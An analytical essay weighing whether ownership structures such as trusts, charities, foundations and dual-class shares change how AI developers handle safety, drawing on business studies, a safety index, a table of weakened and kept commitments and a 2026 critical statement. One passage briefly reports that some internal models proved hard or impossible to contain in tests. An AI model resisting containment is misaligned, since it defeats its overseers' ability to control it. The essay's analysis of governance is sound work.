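The survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership. A founder might hand a company over to a foundation about 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had a chance to join the foundation group. The researchers therefore also compared companies that had already reached the age of 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

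Family firms were much closer to foundation-owned companies, and Thomsen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in how often they closed or merged. Part of the benefit of foundation ownership may therefore come from having any committed owner, whether a founder or a charity. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the foundation-owned ones scored lower than the rest on investment, although the data on research spending were incomplete.

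Foundations don't seem to be lenient with managers. After a loss, managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned company than a family firm. Foundation ownership doesn't seem to reduce profits either. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which is not guaranteed.

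Thomsen and colleagues warn that causation may run the other way, with founders who already think long term choosing foundation ownership. Their sample left out foundations that put charitable work ahead of the business. A Danish industrial foundation succeeds if its company survives, whereas OpenAI's charity is supposed to accept losses, or even give up the race to AGI, if that is better for humanity. The researchers add that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't.

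### Hospitals that gave up nonprofit status

OpenAI's recapitalization has a rough precedent in American hospitals, hundreds of which have switched from nonprofit to for-profit status. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 that switched between 2003 and 2007 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reported that the converted hospitals' profit margins improved, with no effect on death rates, measures of good care, or the proportion of poor and minority patients they treated. Jha told Harvard University (2014) that a hospital's for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

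Comparing hospitals that became for-profit with similar hospitals that did not helps separate the effect of converting from changes that affected every hospital. But AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status* (2014) noted that most of the hospitals that converted were small or medium-sized. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* adds that studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found higher death rates and higher margins.

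The later result is only mildly reassuring about AI because, in theory, nonprofit status matters most when outsiders can't check quality. Outsiders can count deaths in a hospital, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how carefully a developer tested a model.

Averages are also poor evidence about rare disasters. Following 237 hospitals for five years gives 1,185 hospital-years of data. If converting raised each hospital's annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, researchers would expect about one disaster in the whole sample and would have a 31% chance of seeing none. They could easily miss a tenfold increase in the kind of risk that worries people most about AI.

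### Benefit corporations and unequal votes

Benefit corporations would be the closest comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI, but there seems to be no similar study of how benefit corporations behave. Few are publicly traded, and each chooses its own measures of success. Researchers might even struggle to tell which companies are benefit corporations, given how long xAI's change of status went unnoticed.

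Unequal votes have left a much better record. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, followed 9,253 American listings from 1980 to 2024 for up to three years. The last column compares each company with an older one of similar size and valuation:

| Type of company | Listings | Average return | Against similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points better |
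| Technology, equal votes | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, unequal votes | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points worse |
| Other industries, equal votes | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points worse |

The advantage of unequal votes is large in technology and almost disappears elsewhere. Some of it may come from timing. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the technology companies with unequal votes went public in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of those with equal votes. About a fifth of the equal-vote technology companies went public in 1999 or 2000, just before technology shares collapsed. Matching each company with a similar one removes part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

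Ritter measured what shareholders earned, which does not show whether founders kept their promises to anyone else. But the figures help explain why Anthropic's founders and Musk could keep so many votes, since investors in technology companies have had little reason to refuse such terms.

### How AI developers compare on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of AI developers' conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. These are the results for the five American-owned ones:

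| Developer | Who chose most directors | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust had the right to | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | A charity | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | Its founder, who has most of the votes | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Its parent company, which Musk controls | F | D- | F |

The other four, which are Chinese or French, received a D- or an F.

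Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places. If the order had been random, the chance of that would have been 1 in 36 among all nine developers and 1 in 10 among the five American ones. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the ranking doesn't show that ownership made the difference.

The governance grade is little help in judging whether ownership changes what a company does, because it partly measures the company's structure. The risk assessment grade is a fairer comparison, since reviewers based it on tests that developers had carried out, and Google DeepMind matched Anthropic and OpenAI on it. Developers with ordinary owners also differ a great deal. On the index's numerical scale, which runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 0.65 points more than Google DeepMind, which scored 1.36 points more than xAI.

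The reviewers are not neutral about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The four developers that didn't answer the institute's survey all got a D- or an F, so some of the low grades may reflect the missing responses. One of the four, the French company Mistral, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt.

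### Promises kept and weakened

Grades give only a snapshot. This table follows particular promises and decisions over time:

| Date | Developer | Ownership at the time | What it did | Effect on its promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Google | Listed company, founders hold most votes | Dropped its ban on AI for weapons | Weakened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Charity in control, returns capped | Said it might relax safety rules if a rival did | Weakened |
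| October 2025 | OpenAI | Charity in control, returns uncapped | Kept the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security | Narrowed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private, with a trust | Dropped its promise to pause even if rivals didn't | Weakened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private, with a trust | Refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude | Kept |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | Private, with a trust | Restricted access to its Mythos model | Kept |
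| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | Extended its safety rules to models in internal use | Strengthened |
| By November 2026 | OpenAI | Charity in control, returns uncapped | Adopted safety requirements that could slow releases | Strengthened |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models, had included a promise to pause if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. The argument for dropping the promise is that a company that pauses alone falls behind without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and give every company a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping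 the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

The trust gained its right to a board majority that same month, but the public doesn't know whether the trustees supported the change. They may have agreed that pausing alone was pointless, so dropping the promise doesn't prove that the trust is powerless.

The reviewers at the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI still had its profit caps then, so removing them can't have directly caused this change. But investors already expected OpenAI to remove the caps, which may have weakened any restraint the caps provided.

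OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and to not needing to make a financial return, but its filing for 2024 omits both. This may mean little, because the shorter wording is close to that of the Charter OpenAI published in 2018. The October 2025 change matters more because it altered what directors may consider when making decisions.

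Both of Anthropic's cautious decisions in early 2026 lost it business. It lost a contract by refusing the Pentagon, in addition to receiving the supply-chain label. It also gave up sales by limiting who could use its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and write working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic had commercial reasons to be careful too, because a wave of attacks using its model would have brought lawsuits and regulation.

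Anthropic's limits on military work allow a wide range of uses. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### The criticism of November 2026

The day before Anthropic's listing, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement. *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

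The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers. Some signatories run AI businesses.

The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The accusation about the pause is accurate. Mowshowitz gives some support to the one about investors, since he read the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. The lobbying accusation is harder for outsiders to judge, because much lobbying happens in private.

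The Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic first in July, also promoted the statement in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). David Krueger, one of the institute's seven reviewers, signed it. The ranking and the statement are compatible, because Anthropic can be more careful than its rivals and still be less careful than its reputation suggests. Its grade of C+ is also poor for a company that says safety is its purpose.

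Six days after the statement appeared, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described similar worries inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some models had proved hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some staff thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees, including researchers, feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

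A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Both companies described real steps, but Anthropic's statement that it "may" slow down is a weaker commitment than its old policy.

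Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, she found the same fear at a company with a trust and at one controlled by a charity. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that each cared more about beating its competitors than about safety.

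Neither company's structure prevented secrecy about staff complaints. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after the public objected to OpenAI's agreements.

Keeping a model internal is not clearly a sacrifice, because the company can still gain on its rivals by using the model to write code and develop the next one. A decision to stop training would be stronger evidence of restraint, since the company would give up both the sales and the head start.

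### Why the cause is hard to find

Founders choose structures that suit their views. Suppose that careful founders hold back a dangerous model 60% of the time and careless ones 20%, whatever the ownership. If all the careful founders and none of the careless ones set up trusts, companies with trusts will hold back three times as often as companies without them, even if the trusts have no effect. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon fits this pattern, because its chief executive could have made that decision under any form of ownership that left him in charge.

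Following one company through a change of ownership avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's overall grade on the index fell from C+ to C in the second edition after its recapitalization. But the grades of xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai also fell, so the reviewers may have become stricter. OpenAI was also facing stronger competitors and new terms from two attorneys general, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of uncapped returns.

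Competition pushes companies with different owners in the same direction. The four developers that weakened their promises to pause each had a different kind of owner or overseer: a trust, a charity, a listed parent and a founder. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing down, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each made this depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to act first.

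Governments push AI companies both to loosen restrictions and to tighten them. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI. But when Anthropic released Fable 5, a more protected successor to Mythos, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days on national security grounds. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A restricted release may therefore reflect an official order, or the wish to avoid one, as much as a company's own caution.

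Trustees can also act without leaving a public trace. If Anthropic's trustees privately persuaded Amodei to delay a model, outsiders would probably see only a later release date. They would also see no dispute if the trustees did nothing all year, so a lack of public conflict could mean either that the trust is respected enough never to need to remove a director or that nobody listens to it.

### What each case would predict

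Each company's history still favours some explanations over others:

| Case | If ownership matters | If it doesn't | So far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic with its trust | It keeps promises that rivals drop | It weakens them when rivals do | It refused the Pentagon but dropped its pause promise |
| OpenAI before and after October 2025 | It takes more risks for profit once returns have no cap | Nothing much changes at that date | It loosened safety rules before and tightened some after |
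| Google DeepMind | It is clearly less careful than OpenAI | The two behave alike | Both signed with the Pentagon and got a C overall |
| xAI after it dropped benefit status in 2024 | Its safety work gets worse | It stays much the same | Its grade fell from D to F, but only in 2026 |

Developers with four different kinds of owner all backed away from promises to pause, which is the best evidence that ownership matters little. The best evidence that it does matter is Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, so the views of Anthropic's founders explain the refusal at least as well as the company's trust does.

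The xAI case is weaker evidence than it looks. The company's grade fell about two years after it dropped benefit status and soon after SpaceX bought it. If ownership caused the fall, the purchase is a more likely cause than the lost legal status. But Musk controlled the company throughout, so his priorities may explain the grade better than either change.

The most informative cases are disagreements between the people with formal power and the managers. OpenAI had one in November 2023, and the directors got their way for less than a week. Anthropic has had no public disagreement of this kind. If its trust matters, its directors should eventually force a delay that the founders oppose, or at least make the founders explain publicly why they went ahead.

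Departures could provide another test of whether the founders' views or the trust keeps Anthropic careful. If the founders' views do, its conduct should change as founders leave, and if the trust does, its conduct should depend more on who the trustees are. Four of the five original trustees had left by October 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pause promise during those years. But that is only one promise, and competition could explain the change just as well.
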